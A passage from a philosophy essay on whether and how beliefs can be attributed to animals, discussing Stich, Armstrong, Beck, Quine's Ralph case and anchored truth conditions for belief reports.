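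Transparency has to cover more here than in a report about Malcolm's dog and the oak. That reporter only needed a different way of referring to one tree. Armstrong also needs a different way of describing the things or their relations, since "at", "buried" and "bone" are not Fido's words, just as "oak" was not the other dog's.

Stich's first objection is that English has no such construction. A transparent report lets us replace one name or description of a person with another, but Armstrong needs to be able to replace predicates too, with any others that happen to be true of the same things. Predicates that are true of exactly the same things are called co-extensive, and we can see what goes wrong from an example:

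(1) Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class.

(2) As it happens, the people who are going to audit Jones's class are exactly the people who have seen a captive giant panda give birth.

(3) So Jones believes that the chairman has seen a captive giant panda give birth.

No reading of (1) implies (3), because Jones may never have thought about pandas. So when we say that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard, we cannot mean what Armstrong thinks we mean.

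Stich regards this as a fairly superficial problem, because Armstrong could grant the point about English and simply introduce a new verb. Stich defines one for him, "believes*":

S believes* that R(*a*₁, ..., *a*ₙ) if and only if there are terms *a*₁′, ..., *a*ₙ′ that refer to the same things as *a*₁, ..., *a*ₙ, and a predicate R′ that is true of the same things as R (or nearly so), such that "S believes that R′(*a*₁′, ..., *a*ₙ′)" is true when read opaquely.

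Jones does believe* that the chairman has seen a panda give birth. This sounds absurd but is harmless, because "believe*" has only its defined meaning. Fido can believe* that there is a bone in the yard without having our concept of a bone.

The words "or nearly so" create a problem, because how closely Fido's concept matches our word "bone" depends on which objects we count. His concept covers convincing fakes and leaves out the bones he ignores. If only actual objects count, the match may be close enough today. But if a pet company started making soy-coated plastic bones by the million, the match would become poor, and "Fido believes* that there is a bone in the yard" would become false, although nothing about Fido or his yard had changed. If possible objects count too, the match was poor all along. It would be better to hold fixed what people actually bury in this yard, as the truth-guarantee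 allows, than to require a match everywhere.

### A complete list and still no sentence

Stich's more serious objection is to the end of the definition, which implies that "Fido believes* that there is a bone in the yard" can be true only if some opaque report about Fido is true. Armstrong assumes that such a report exists and that we have yet to discover it, but Stich argues that no discovery about dogs could supply it.

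Suppose Fido will run through all his tricks for a bone but refuses biscuits and table scraps. Stich grants that this is enough to give him some concept or other. Suppose also that psychologists find that Fido shows his response to bones when, and only when, something has every property on a long list, P1 to Pm, covering shape, surface, hardness, colour and chemistry. We now put such a bone in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. What does he believe?

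According to the case against animal beliefs, we cannot say that Fido believes there is a bone in front of him. It would be even worse to say he believes there is an object in front of him with properties P1 through Pm, since only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. So we might know precisely which things Fido's concept covers and still have no sentence that gives the content of his belief.

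Stich explains this by claiming that we are comfortable attributing content to a belief only if we can assume that the believer has a broad network of related beliefs much like our own. Davidson made a similar claim, but he required the related beliefs to be mostly true rather than to agree with ours. If Stich is right, more research on dogs will only show us in more detail how little their beliefs agree with ours.

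Coining a word does not let us state Fido's belief exactly. Suppose a "fidobone" is anything with all of P1 to Pm. The word then picks out the right things, and "Fido believes that there is a fidobone in front of him" mentions no chemistry. But we would learn the word either from the list or as a name for whatever excites Fido, and Fido thinks of the bone in neither way. To use the word as he uses his concept, we would have to recognize fidobones as he does, partly by smells we can hardly detect.

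Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between expressing a thought and describing it. We express a thought in our language when we find words that represent the same things in the same way. We describe it when we talk about the thought and say where it resembles ours and where it doesn't. "Fidobone" and the list P1 to Pm describe Fido's concept very well. Stich's objection shows that they do not express it, but not that Fido has no concept to express.

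### "A little bit they do"

Stich concludes that we expect beliefs to play a certain role among perceptions, desires and actions, and to have a content that we can put into words. These two properties nearly always occur together in people we know. In what Stich calls more exotic subjects, whether human, animal or artificial, a state can have one without the other, because a creature's states may be organised just as ours are while its stock of beliefs is very different. Fido's states play the role but have no content that we can specify, which raises the question of whether we should call them beliefs.

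If we say yes, we can never complete the sentence "Fido believes that ...". Stich adds that we then have no obvious account of when such a belief is true. Since good inferences are those that generally lead from truths to truths, he argues, we also have hardly any account of what would make Fido's inferences rational.

If Fido has no belief because we cannot state exactly what he believes, then some people have no beliefs either. A scientist of the distant future, explaining a theory utterly unlike any we know, would not be expressing a belief. Worse, whether a state counted as a belief would depend on how similar the creature's other beliefs were to ours. No serious science of behaviour would draw a line there, because Fido's similarity to us does not affect what causes him to dig.

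Stich concludes that there is no answer to whether animals have beliefs, and paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." His reason is that our ordinary concept of belief does not divide its features into necessary and optional ones. Content is one of the more central features, although he thinks it would be among the first to go if psychologists revised the concept for their own purposes.

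Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, take Stich to be a sceptic who allows that animals may have beliefs but denies that we could ever be justified in attributing them. That fits his argument about the list, but his verdict seems to go further. A sceptic thinks there is a fact about Fido that we cannot discover, whereas Stich thinks that even knowing everything about Fido would not settle whether to call his states beliefs.

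Stich probably exaggerates one of the problems with saying that Fido has beliefs. Suppose Fido's owner digs up the bone while Fido is asleep. Fido goes out, digs, and finds an empty hole. He was wrong on any account of his belief that anyone is likely to propose, and we can know this without being able to state exactly when he would have been right. It remains unclear what to say about odd cases, such as a fake bone. This suggests that Fido's state has a truth condition of its own, which we know in part. A belief whose content we cannot state exactly is very different from a belief with no content, but Stich's phrase "specifiable content" makes it easy to confuse the two.

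### Why our words do not fit

Anyone who thinks that Fido's belief has a content needs to explain why we can't state that content precisely. Jacob Beck considers four explanations in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), which Danón discusses in detail. Beck is a realist, meaning he thinks that animals really have inner states with content and that these states help cause their behaviour. He calls the claim to be explained the indeterminacy thesis: we currently can't characterise the contents of those states precisely in language.

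Armstrong thought, in effect, that researchers just need more time to work out exactly what animals believe. Beck replies that we have learned a great deal from forty years of experiments about how animals think, but are no closer to sentences that capture what they think. If lack of time were the only problem, we would expect to have at least some of these sentences by now.

Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, accepts that it is harder to know what animals think because they cannot tell us. But we can often learn what people think without asking them. For example, we can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples by offering her both on several occasions and seeing which she takes. Beck also describes a chimpanzee called Sarah, who could choose the object needed to finish what someone was doing. For a person who couldn't get at some bananas she picked a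 stick and not a key, but for a person trapped in a cage she picked the key. Some researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others objected at once. Researchers also taught Sarah a rudimentary language, but Beck thinks this only replaced the puzzle of what she was thinking with the puzzle of what her words meant.

A third explanation is that the contents of animal thoughts are unfamiliar to us. Danón reports that Beck compares us to a historian who wants to know what Aristotle meant by *psyche*, or a student who hears her physics teacher talk about inertia. Both can master the unfamiliar contents with enough study, so if animal contents were merely unfamiliar, we should have been able to master them too. Beck also cites Susan Carey's evidence that people and many animals share a basic stock of representations, for example of physical objects and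 of agents, which would make animal contents less foreign than they seem.

Danón is not persuaded. The historian may understand *psyche* well and still find no modern word or phrase that means the same. Translators often write long notes for this reason, and these notes describe a meaning without expressing it. Beck himself thinks that our language fits the shared stock of representations badly, even when they are our own. So contents can be familiar, in that we have them too, and still divide up the world differently from our words.

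Beck prefers the fourth explanation, that animal thoughts have a different format from sentences. We can translate a foreign sentence largely because its words turn up in other sentences and we can match each word with one of ours. We cannot do this if the parts of an animal's thought do not correspond to words. Beck asks what the correct translation of the *Mona Lisa* would be. "A woman smirking slyly" is too coarse, because there are many ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows only one. We could list the colour at each of thousands of points, but that would be a set of instructions for reproducing the painting, not a translation of it. Likewise, a list of the keys to press to type out a newspaper's front page would be about keys, not the news. Beck is claiming only that animals do not think in sentences like ours, not that they think in pictures.

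This seems to be what went wrong with P1 to Pm. We can use the list to build something that will excite Fido, much as we can use the list of colours to reproduce the painting, but we should not expect either list to specify what the original represents.

Danón agrees that format causes some of the trouble. If we say that one dog perceives that another is angry, we suggest that the first dog has a separate idea of anger that it could apply to any creature. It may only have registered one particular pattern of posture, sound and smell, and be unable to recognise anger in a different body. But she thinks that format cannot explain all of the trouble. The *Mona Lisa* does represent a woman, so "woman" is a correct description, though an incomplete one. We cannot describe Fido's belief correctly just by choosing a more general word. "Food" seems safer than "bone", but it implies ideas that Fido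 presumably lacks, such as that animals must eat to survive. It is also too broad, since a dog may gnaw bones and ignore noodles. Danón concludes that our words fit animal thoughts poorly partly because the contents of those thoughts differ from ours.

Danón's contrast between the painting and the dog may be less sharp than this suggests. "Woman" has a rich set of connections too, and no patch of paint has any of them. We say the painting represents a woman as a woman because it was made by and for people who already had that concept. Fido's state has no such audience. But we can still say that it concerns the thing his owner buried, which is a bone, and that is roughly all Armstrong wanted to say. Danón's argument is more convincing as a warning about which further thoughts to expect of Fido than as a proof that "bone" is wrong.

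### When an approximation is good enough

Beck thinks we can approximate what animals think but never state it precisely. Whether this is a serious limitation depends on what we want to use reports of belief for. Starzak and Newen think approximations are enough to explain behaviour. They take the argument against animal belief to rest on the claims that we may attribute beliefs to animals only if we can attribute specific ones, and that we cannot attribute specific ones. They reject both claims.

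They argue against the former that we can find out whether a creature has beliefs before we know which beliefs it has. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, and once we know that an ant has registered the smell, we know more or less what it will do. A belief does not by itself tell us what someone will do. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home for fear of skin cancer. So we should ask whether an animal can combine a piece of information with different desires and other information, and use it in new ways. Learning alone does not show that it can. A piping plover lures predators from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, and it can learn which people are harmless, but it uses what it has learned only to decide when to perform this routine.

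Starzak and Newen think that this kind of flexibility comes in degrees, so states can be more or less belief-like. By this test, Fido's state is more belief-like if he also guards the spot when another dog comes near, or leaves the bone buried until he is hungry. They concede in a note that picking out such patterns may already involve attributing some content, for instance when we say what an animal has learned. They treat such attributions as a provisional way to find animals worth studying more closely.

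As for specific beliefs, Starzak and Newen point out that no two people have exactly the same network of beliefs. If a report had to match the believer's network perfectly, we could not report what our neighbours believe, let alone people who lived two thousand years ago. This does not refute Stich, who, as they acknowledge, asks only that the networks be similar enough. But they object that he assumes we know how much similarity is enough. They think this depends on the context, including what the listener knows. If Tom thinks that Jake stole Connor's car, and Connor knows Jake only as T-Bone, it is helpful to tell Connor that Tom thinks T-Bone stole it.

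They also quote Beck as saying that we distort some of our own thoughts when we put them into words. Our sense of roughly how many things we are looking at may be one of these thoughts. If indeterminacy "begins at home", as Beck puts it, it cannot by itself be a reason to deny that animals have beliefs.

Starzak and Newen give the example of a three-year-old who believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow. Her belief explains why she starts painting him a picture, even though she could not say what an uncle is. They suggest that we tacitly understand such a report relative to what children of that age can do, and that we do the same with animals. They apply this to rats trained in an eight-arm maze, which can learn that ordinary food in one arm in the morning means chocolate in another at midday. They think the rat believes this conditional in a basic way, while a five-year-old who learned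 the same thing would connect it with far more.

The child is an easier case than Fido, though. "Uncle Bob" picks out a man she knows, so the report is fine if we read it transparently. She will also learn what an uncle is in a few years, whereas the dog in Stich's argument will never learn the concepts used to report its belief. Starzak and Newen offer better support for reports about Fido. They claim that people and many animals share basic abilities, such as recognising an object again, treating it as lasting, and learning what it can be used for. A report that relies only on these abilities has a good chance of being roughly right.

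### Two sentences for Fido

We can try this out on two rough reports:

(F1) Fido believes that there is a bone buried by the fence.

(F2) Fido believes that there is something meaty to gnaw buried by the fence.

Suppose Fido watches his owner bury a meaty bone. While Fido is indoors, an experimenter sometimes replaces the bone with something else. When Fido uncovers the object, he may treat it as what he was looking for and stop digging, or he may push it aside and keep digging. On some days the experimenter leaves the hole empty to see how long Fido searches.

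| What is in the hole | Prediction from (F1) | Prediction from (F2) |
|---|---|---|
| The meaty bone | Fido stops digging | Fido stops digging |
| A fake he cannot tell from a bone | Fido stops digging | Fido stops digging |
| A bone boiled until it has no taste or smell | Fido stops digging, if he can tell it is a bone | Fido digs on |
| A strip of dried meat | Fido digs on | Fido stops digging |

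The convincing fake doesn't help us choose between the two reports, because Fido stops whichever one is correct. Under (F1), he stops because he mistakes the plastic for a bone, and under (F2), because he has found what he expected. The dried meat and the boiled bone are more useful, since the two reports lead to different predictions about them.

Even then, a defender of (F1) could say that Fido digs past the boiled bone only because he doesn't realise that it is a bone. To give him the chance to realise it, the experimenter could let him watch her boil a bone he has just been gnawing, or spend some weeks rewarding him with a game for picking out bones of every sort, boiled or not. If he then starts to treat the boiled bone as what he was looking for, (F1) becomes more plausible. If nothing of this kind ever changes his behaviour, we have little reason left to think that he cares whether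 the thing is a bone rather than whether it is good to gnaw. Stich assumes that Fido could never learn the difference between real and fake bones, which favours (F2). But Fido is imaginary, and we would need experiments to find out whether an actual dog could learn it.

Even if tests favoured (F2), it would not state Fido's belief exactly. Fido may have no more idea of meat than of bones, and further tests might favour "something salty and firm" over "something meaty". We have no reason to expect such tests to leave us with a single sentence. But they can show that some sentences are better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that we cannot say what Fido believes. Either report is good enough for someone who only wants to know why Fido is digging by the fence and not by the gate.

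However, if the hole contains a good fake, Fido is mistaken according to (F1) but not (F2), though he behaves the same way in either case. So a report can be accurate enough to explain what Fido does and still be wrong about whether his belief is true. In a yard where people bury only real bones, this problem won't arise, and his owner can keep using the word "bone" to describe what he believes.

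## Ralph and the man on the beach: human beliefs reported in words the believer would not use

Fido's owner uses the word "bone" to report what Fido believes, although Fido may not think of the thing he is digging for as a bone. The same mismatch arises when one adult reports another's belief, even when the believer understands every word of the report, so the differences between dogs and people can't fully explain it.

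The standard example comes from W. V. Quine's "Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes" (1956). Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and suspects he is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he thinks he has seen only once, at the beach. He would deny that the man at the beach is a spy. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know this.

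Whether to say that Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy depends on why someone is asking. If Ortcutt is a spy and his handler wants to know whether anyone suspects him, the answer is yes, and the handler has reason to act. If the town is choosing a treasurer and wants to know whether Ralph would object to Ortcutt, the helpful answer is no.

Quine distinguished two senses of "believes". In the notional sense, belief relates Ralph to a complete proposition, such as that the man in the brown hat is a spy. In the relational sense, it relates Ralph, the attribute of being a spy, and Ortcutt himself. Relational reports are transparent, so the report that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy stays true however we refer to Ortcutt. Ralph also believes Ortcutt not to be a spy, because of what he thinks about the man at the beach. Quine did not conclude that Ralph contradicts himself, because Ralph can believe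 a man to be a spy and also believe him not to be one, without believing of him that he both is and isn't a spy.

A relational report leaves out how Ralph thinks of Ortcutt, which matters when we want to predict what Ralph will do. Suppose he is about to meet Ortcutt at a garden party. If we know only that he believes Ortcutt to be a spy, we can't tell whether he will shake Ortcutt's hand or ring the police. Adding that he also believes Ortcutt not to be a spy doesn't help, because what he does will depend on whether Ortcutt is wearing the hat.

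In ordinary conversation, people often know which way of thinking of something is relevant without spelling it out. Openshaw, in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, describes Ann, who hears rustling in her garden at night and thinks that her neighbour Casey is sabotaging her prize vegetables. The rustling is actually her cat, Bruce, who she thinks is trailing behind her. Her grandchildren, who can see the cat from a window, may truly say that Ann believes that Bruce is Casey. Two neighbours who know nothing about the noise may truly say that Ann believes that Bruce is trailing behind her. It doesn't follow from these two reports that Ann thinks Casey is trailing behind her. Openshaw's explanation is that the conversation determines which of Ann's two ways of thinking of the cat the name "Bruce" has to match.

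### Describing a belief without specifying it

Most theories of belief reports assume that a that-clause gives the content of the belief, so that "A believes that p" can be true only if the proposition that p is among the things A believes. Bach (1997), in *Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs*, calls this the Specification Assumption and rejects it, using a case from Saul Kripke. Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and of Paderewski the statesman, and doesn't realise that they were one man. He thinks that the pianist had musical talent and that the statesman had none. It seems true that Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent, and equally true that he believes that Paderewski had none. Yet Peter has made no logical error. If each that-clause only describes one of Peter's beliefs, and the belief itself is more specific than the description, we don't have to say that he believes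 a proposition and its negation.

Even the more specific report that Peter believes that Paderewski the pianist had musical talent might not fully specify what he believes, because he could have heard two recordings and taken them to be by two pianists of the same name, one gifted and one not. Bach acknowledges that every case is potentially like this, and regards it as a puzzle for his own approach. Stich complains that no sentence gives the content of Fido's belief, but if Bach is right, we rarely have such a sentence for one another's beliefs either.

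In *A Puzzle about Belief Reports* (2000), Bach does not specify how closely the clause in a belief report must fit the belief. In a passage that Brogaard quotes in *Beliefs Do Not Report Beliefs (More on the Specification Assumption)* (2006), Bach says that this relation "would vary from one context to another". He explains what a true report need not do, but gives no test for telling true reports from false ones.

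His view also has an odd consequence, which Brogaard points out. Suppose John is as confused as Peter. Jason says that John believes Paderewski had musical talent, and Delia replies that Jason is wrong. If Jason has the pianist in mind and Delia the statesman, both may be right, although they sound as if they disagree. Brogaard accepts this on the ground that "believes" expresses different relations in the two remarks. It is harder to accept about Fido. If one person says Fido believes there is a bone by the fence and another denies it, we would like to say more than that they are using different standards.

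A related distinction, from *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999), is better suited to animals. In the material use of belief, we report what someone in fact believes "whether she knows it or not", and the content we report can go beyond her cognitive capacities. In the intentional use, we try to reproduce the believer's own way of thinking, so that the believer would accept the report if she knew the language. A dog can't accept a report, so we can't check in this way whether we have reproduced its way of thinking. The material use doesn't need this check, but we still need some limit on how far a report can go beyond what the believer could think.

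One possible limit is that the report and the belief must concern the same things. Brogaard's *Bach and Chalmers on Belief Reports* (2006) describes a version of David Chalmers's view on which "A believes that p" is true only if A endorses a proposition that concerns the same objects and properties as p and presents them in a way that suits the reporter's context. (Openshaw lists Chalmers's later work among the few theories that drop the requirement of sameness.) The view Brogaard describes fits Ralph's case well, since his belief and the report both concern Ortcutt and being a spy.

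It doesn't handle a case that Openshaw adapts from Rachel Goodman. The Queen decides to give a medal each year to an MI6 agent. The files are secret, so her assistant, M, rolls a die to choose a continent, gets Asia, and looks up the best agent there, who is Bond. M tells the Queen only that a spy has been selected. At the ceremony, which the Queen does not attend, M says, "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero." Openshaw takes this to be true, although the Queen has never heard of Bond and thinks only that whichever spy was selected is a hero. Her thought would have been the same if the die had landed on Africa, and it is connected with Bond by a fact that M knows and she doesn't.

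### The film and the patient

David Israel and John Perry, in "What Is Information?" (1990), give an example of the same kind of connection that doesn't involve beliefs. A doctor holds up an X-ray film and says it shows that her patient has a broken leg. The pattern on the film doesn't identify the patient, so by itself the film carries only the information that whoever was in front of the machine has a broken leg. Israel and Perry call this pure information. Given the further fact that the film is of this patient, it also carries the information that this patient has a broken leg, which they call incremental information. If a nurse has mixed up the envelopes, the film may be an accurate image of somebody else's leg, and the doctor's mistake is to assume that it is her patient's.

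Belief reports can work in the same way. The reporter's anchors connect the agent's state with Ortcutt or Bond, as the fact about whose film it is connects the film with the patient. We can now state the truth-guarantee precisely:

(G) Given anchors A, a report "S believes that p" passes if S is in a state with truth condition q and, necessarily, if A and q are true, so is p.

In symbols, this necessary connection is □((A ∧ q) → p), where □ means "it is necessary that".

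For Ralph, the parts are as follows:

(A) The man in the brown hat whom Ralph has been glimpsing is Ortcutt.

(q) The man in the brown hat whom Ralph has been glimpsing is a spy.

(p) Ortcutt is a spy.

If (A) and (q) are true, (p) must be true. (q) alone doesn't guarantee (p), since Ralph might have glimpsed Ortcutt's brother. Someone might object that because Ralph has seen the man, his suspicion is already about Ortcutt, and (q) and (p) are the same claim. In that case, we don't need (A) to get from Ralph's state to the report, though (A) still helps explain why his state is about Ortcutt. This objection doesn't apply to the Queen, who has never met Bond.

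The man at the beach is also Ortcutt, so "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is not a spy" also counts as true. "Ralph believes that Ortcutt both is and is not a spy" does not, because Ralph has no single state that guarantees it. These are the verdicts Quine wanted.

We get them only if we take Ralph's states one at a time. The published account closest to (G) instead combines the anchors with everything the person believes. In *Revisionist reporting*, Blumberg and Lederman (2020) discuss Pete, an expert on teaching tennis who believes every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six. Ann's aunt wants Ann's father to sign her up, and tells him, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." Blumberg and Lederman treat propositions as sets of possible worlds. On their first proposal, the aunt's report is true if Ann can learn in ten lessons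 in every world compatible with both what Pete believes and the background fact that she is six.

Ralph's beliefs are incompatible with the background facts, because he takes the man in the hat and the man at the beach to be two people. If we combine all his beliefs with the fact that both men are Ortcutt, no possible world is left. Every proposition is then trivially true in all the remaining worlds, so Ralph would count as believing everything. Blumberg and Lederman notice the same problem for a version of Pete who thinks that a boy called Jonny is the only six-year-old. They solve it by considering what Pete would believe if he revised his beliefs in light of the fact about Ann. We could do this for Ralph too, but we would have to know what he would conclude on learning that he had been watching one man. He might decide that the pillar of the community is a spy, or that the man in the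 hat is harmless. If we instead combine each of his belief states with the facts separately, we don't need to know this, but we do need to tell the states apart. This is easy with Ralph, because he formed his two opinions of Ortcutt separately, but it may be harder with an animal.

### A dog outside a door

Suppose a dog follows its master down the hall, sees her go through the study door and close it, and lies down facing the door, whining. We say that it thinks its master is behind the study door. Suppose, too, that its state is accurate if and only if the one who smells and walks like that is on the far side of that barrier. Then we need at least two anchors:

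(A1) The one who smells and walks like that is the dog's master.

(A2) That barrier is the study door.

Given (A1) and (A2), the dog's state can't be accurate unless its master is behind the study door, so the report passes. The dog needn't have any idea what a study or a master is. For each of our words, Armstrong looked for a canine concept that applies to much the same things, whereas (A1) and (A2) only have to be true in this house.

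The dog would not use the word "behind" either, and Morton's account of tracking shows why this need not matter. He proposes that a relation like the following is central to some beliefs about where things are. An agent believes that an object stands in a certain spatial relation to a place if the agent locates the place and locates the object at a second place that does stand in that relation to the first. The agent has to do the locating, but whether one place is behind another is a fact about the places. So if the dog locates the door and locates its master at a spot that is in fact behind the door, we can supply the word "behind" ourselves.

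Morton also suggests how we could come to report such relations with that-clauses. Tracking relates an animal, an object and some feature of the object, such as its location, and three-part relations like this are awkward to talk about. English often replaces one part of a relation with an embedded sentence. Instead of "Toby painted the wall red", we can say "Toby painted the wall so that it was red". Similarly, instead of saying that the dog locates its master at a certain place, we can say that it thinks she is there. But once a construction can take a sentence, it can take any sentence, so "Toby painted the wall so that there is life on Mars" and "the dog thinks that there is life on Mars" are both grammatical.

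This would help to explain why belief reports so easily attribute more than the underlying states contain. Morton thinks tracking relations are restricted to certain families of attributes, such as locations, colours and species, where we can easily understand what it would be to keep track of which one an object has. Being a spy does not obviously belong to any such family, so his account fits the dog better than it fits Ralph, who has to supply the idea of a spy himself.

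### Reports that pass too easily

As it stands, (G) permits many reports that nobody would accept. There could not be a largest prime number, so there is no possible situation in which the dog's state is accurate and there is a largest prime. The dog therefore counts as believing that there is none. Tancredi and Sharvit make this objection to Jaakko Hintikka's theory, on which people believe whatever the totality of their beliefs entails, and so believe all of mathematics. A state that cannot be accurate causes even more trouble. If a student thinks that Tully was not Cicero, and this is impossible, then (G) allows us to report her as believing anything.

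The test also allows weak disjunctions. If the dog's master is behind the study door, it follows that either she is behind the study door or it is raining in Oslo, but it would be absurd to say that the dog believes this disjunction.

The obvious response is that rain in Oslo has nothing to do with what the dog believes. Stephen Yablo, in *Aboutness* (2014), and Kit Fine, in a series of papers from the same decade, make this idea precise by distinguishing what a proposition merely implies from what it contains. For Yablo, one proposition is part of another if the other implies it and its subject matter is included in the other's. Fine's definition uses the different ways in which a proposition can be made true. One proposition contains another if:

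(i) every way of making the first true includes a way of making the second true, and

(ii) every way of making the second true is included in a way of making the first true.

"She is behind the study door" doesn't contain the disjunction about Oslo, because rain there is one way of making the disjunction true and isn't part of any way of being behind a door. It also doesn't contain anything about prime numbers. We can rule out both kinds of absurd report by requiring the reported proposition to be part of what the anchors and the agent's state jointly amount to, rather than just to follow from it.

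But the requirement also excludes reports that we want to keep. When we aren't sure exactly what an animal has in mind, we often choose a cautious, vaguer description, such as "The dog thinks she is in the house." This report fails clause (ii), because her being in the kitchen is one way of making it true that she is in the house, and it is not included in any way of being behind the study door. Yet it would be strange if the dog could believe that its master is behind the study door but we could not truly say that it believes she is in the house. We could drop clause (ii), but that would again allow the report about the rain in Oslo.

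Content-parthood doesn't remove the anchors either. "That barrier is the study door" is part of what (A2) and the dog's state jointly amount to, so we would have to say that the dog believes it. Blumberg and Lederman deal with a similar problem about Pete. It sounds wrong to say that Pete believes that Ann is six, even if we can truly say that he believes she can learn tennis. They therefore require that the reported proposition not follow from the background information alone. A report that Pete thinks Ann is six *and* can learn tennis sounds wrong too, although the background information doesn't entail the whole conjunction. This suggests using the idea of parts in a different way, by requiring that no part of the reported proposition follow from the anchors alone. (We would have to make an exception for things that the report merely presupposes, such as Ann's existence.)

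We could instead require the agent to track whether p. This rules out the report about prime numbers, because whether there is a largest prime could not have been otherwise, so no state of the dog's can depend on it. It also rules out the disjunction, because rain in Oslo would make it true without affecting the dog. Whether the vaguer report passes depends on how the dog behaves. Suppose it waits outside whichever room its master is in, and goes to its basket when she leaves the house. Then its behaviour depends on whether she is in the house, and we have good reason to say that it thinks she is. This seems a better result than content-parthood gives.

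The tracking requirement is much too strong for beliefs in general, since mathematicians believe that there is no largest prime. But a mathematician can entertain that proposition and judge it true, so we don't need (G) to justify reporting the belief. The requirement is more plausible for agents that cannot entertain the proposition they are said to believe.

### Blaming the agent for the right mistake

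Under (G), the reported proposition is true if the agent's state is accurate, but it can also be true when the state is inaccurate. Suppose Fido's state is accurate if there is something meaty to gnaw by the fence, and his owner says that he believes there is a bone there. She holds fixed, as her anchor, that anything meaty buried in this yard is a bone, so her report satisfies (G). Now suppose the only thing buried by the fence is a boiled bone with nothing meaty left on it. Her anchor is still true, and there is a bone by the fence. The belief she reports is therefore true, although the state that led Fido to dig is inaccurate.

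We can prevent this by requiring a guarantee in both directions:

(G2) Given anchors A, it is necessary that q is true if and only if p is true.

The owner's report fails (G2) because her anchor allows for bones without meat. If she can also hold fixed that every bone buried in the yard still has meat on it, the report passes, and it can't misplace Fido's mistake as long as that remains true. (G2) also excludes the prime numbers, because the dog's state can be inaccurate even though the mathematics can't be false. It excludes the disjunction too, unless the reporter can hold fixed that Oslo is dry.

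Like the requirement of content-parthood, (G2) rules out harmlessly vague reports. The dog's master can be in the house without being behind the study door, so "the dog thinks she is in the house" fails unless we can hold fixed that she has gone nowhere else in it. Reports that apply a general belief to one person fail too. Ann might be able to learn tennis in ten lessons even if some other six-year-old couldn't. Pete's general belief about six-year-olds would then be false, while the belief the aunt attributes to him would be true. Forbidding all such reports would be excessive, but a reporter who wants to say that an agent is mistaken or right about something needs (G2) or something close to it. For a reporter who only wants to explain why the dog is lying in the hall, (G) and tracking are enough.

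Even (G) is too strict for some good reports. Openshaw describes Lisa, who judges by eye that a picture frame is roughly 30 centimetres long. We can usually report that she thinks it is roughly 12 inches long. Suppose her judgment is true if the frame is between 29 and 31 centimetres long, and the reported proposition is true if it is between 11.5 and 12.5 inches long. If the frame were 29.1 centimetres long, which is just under 11.5 inches, her judgment would be true and the reported proposition false. Nobody would withdraw the report because of this. We could say that the report was only approximate, or we could count the fact that the frame is not such a borderline size as an anchor. The second option keeps (G) intact, but it shows how tempting it is to rescue a report by adding another anchor.

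### Which facts can be anchors

With enough anchors, any belief report passes. Suppose a reporter wants to say that the dog believes coffee has become more expensive, and it has. She can't use that fact as an anchor, because we have ruled out reports that follow from the anchors alone. But she can use the anchor that either the dog's master is not behind the study door or coffee has become more expensive. This is true, and it entails nothing about coffee by itself, but together with the dog's state it entails that coffee has become more expensive. Stich's objection to Armstrong also applies here, since a coincidence about auditors and pandas will turn Jones's belief about an audit into one about a panda.

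Blumberg and Lederman face a version of this problem. In their final account, the background fact must be the true answer to a question salient in the conversation, such as whether Ann is six. They admit that they can't yet say which questions are available, and that without a theory of this, their account may seem to make too many reports true.

The requirement that an anchor tie elements of the agent's state to particular objects, places or kinds excludes the fact about coffee, which ties nothing in the dog's state to anything, but it doesn't exclude every contrived anchor. Blumberg and Holguín, in *Ultra-Liberal Attitude Reports*, use an argument they credit to Kripke. Suppose Pete falsely believes that it is Tuesday (any false belief will do). Let "Dee" stand for the tallest six-year-old if it is Tuesday, and for the Eiffel Tower if it isn't. Pete presumably believes, at least implicitly,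 that Dee can learn to play tennis in ten lessons. Since it isn't Tuesday, Dee is in fact the Eiffel Tower. If we may use this fact as an anchor, Pete believes that the Eiffel Tower can learn to play tennis.

The X-ray example suggests that such anchors fail because they connect an element of the agent's state to something it does not depend on. The film is of this patient because her leg was in front of the machine, and the pattern would have been different if the leg had been whole. Similarly, Ralph has his suspicion because he saw Ortcutt, and the dog is in the hall because its master walked down it. But the Eiffel Tower played no part in producing Pete's opinions about tennis, and the chairman's experience of pandas made no difference to what Jones expected. So we might require an anchor to connect the element to something it does depend on, as Morton's tracking relations do.

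This would also exclude the aunt's report about Pete, since nothing about Ann affected his views on six-year-olds. Similar remarks are common and sound fine. Blumberg and Holguín imagine a player who spots a booby trap in a computer game and says that the game's designer, who has never heard of him, "thought that I was going to fall for that". They discuss the principle that a sincere remark that sounds fine is true, other things being equal, but they don't commit to such remarks being true. Blumberg and Lederman take them to be true, without arguing for this directly, and regard them as shorthand. On their view, the aunt is telling Ann's father roughly what Pete would think if he were part of their conversation and knew what they know.

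It doesn't matter much here whether the aunt's report is literally true, because we can't explain reports about the dog in the same way. Pete would draw the conclusion himself if somebody introduced him to Ann and told him her age, but nobody can tell the dog that the barrier is the door of a study. So our report that the dog thinks its master is behind the study door can't be shorthand for what it would think if it knew what we know. The report has to depend on how the dog's state is actually connected with its master and the door.

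We can test that connection by changing where the master is or who wears her coat. Suppose she climbs out of the study window and whistles from the garden. If the dog gets up and runs outside, this is some evidence that its state depended on where she was. Suppose that on another day a visitor wears her coat into the study while she is upstairs. If the dog follows the visitor and whines at the door as before, perhaps it was keeping track of the coat. (A1) would then have to be about the coat's owner, and "the dog thinks its master is behind the study door" would be acceptable only on days when nobody else was wearing the coat.

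## The thermostat and the chess program: whether usefulness is enough

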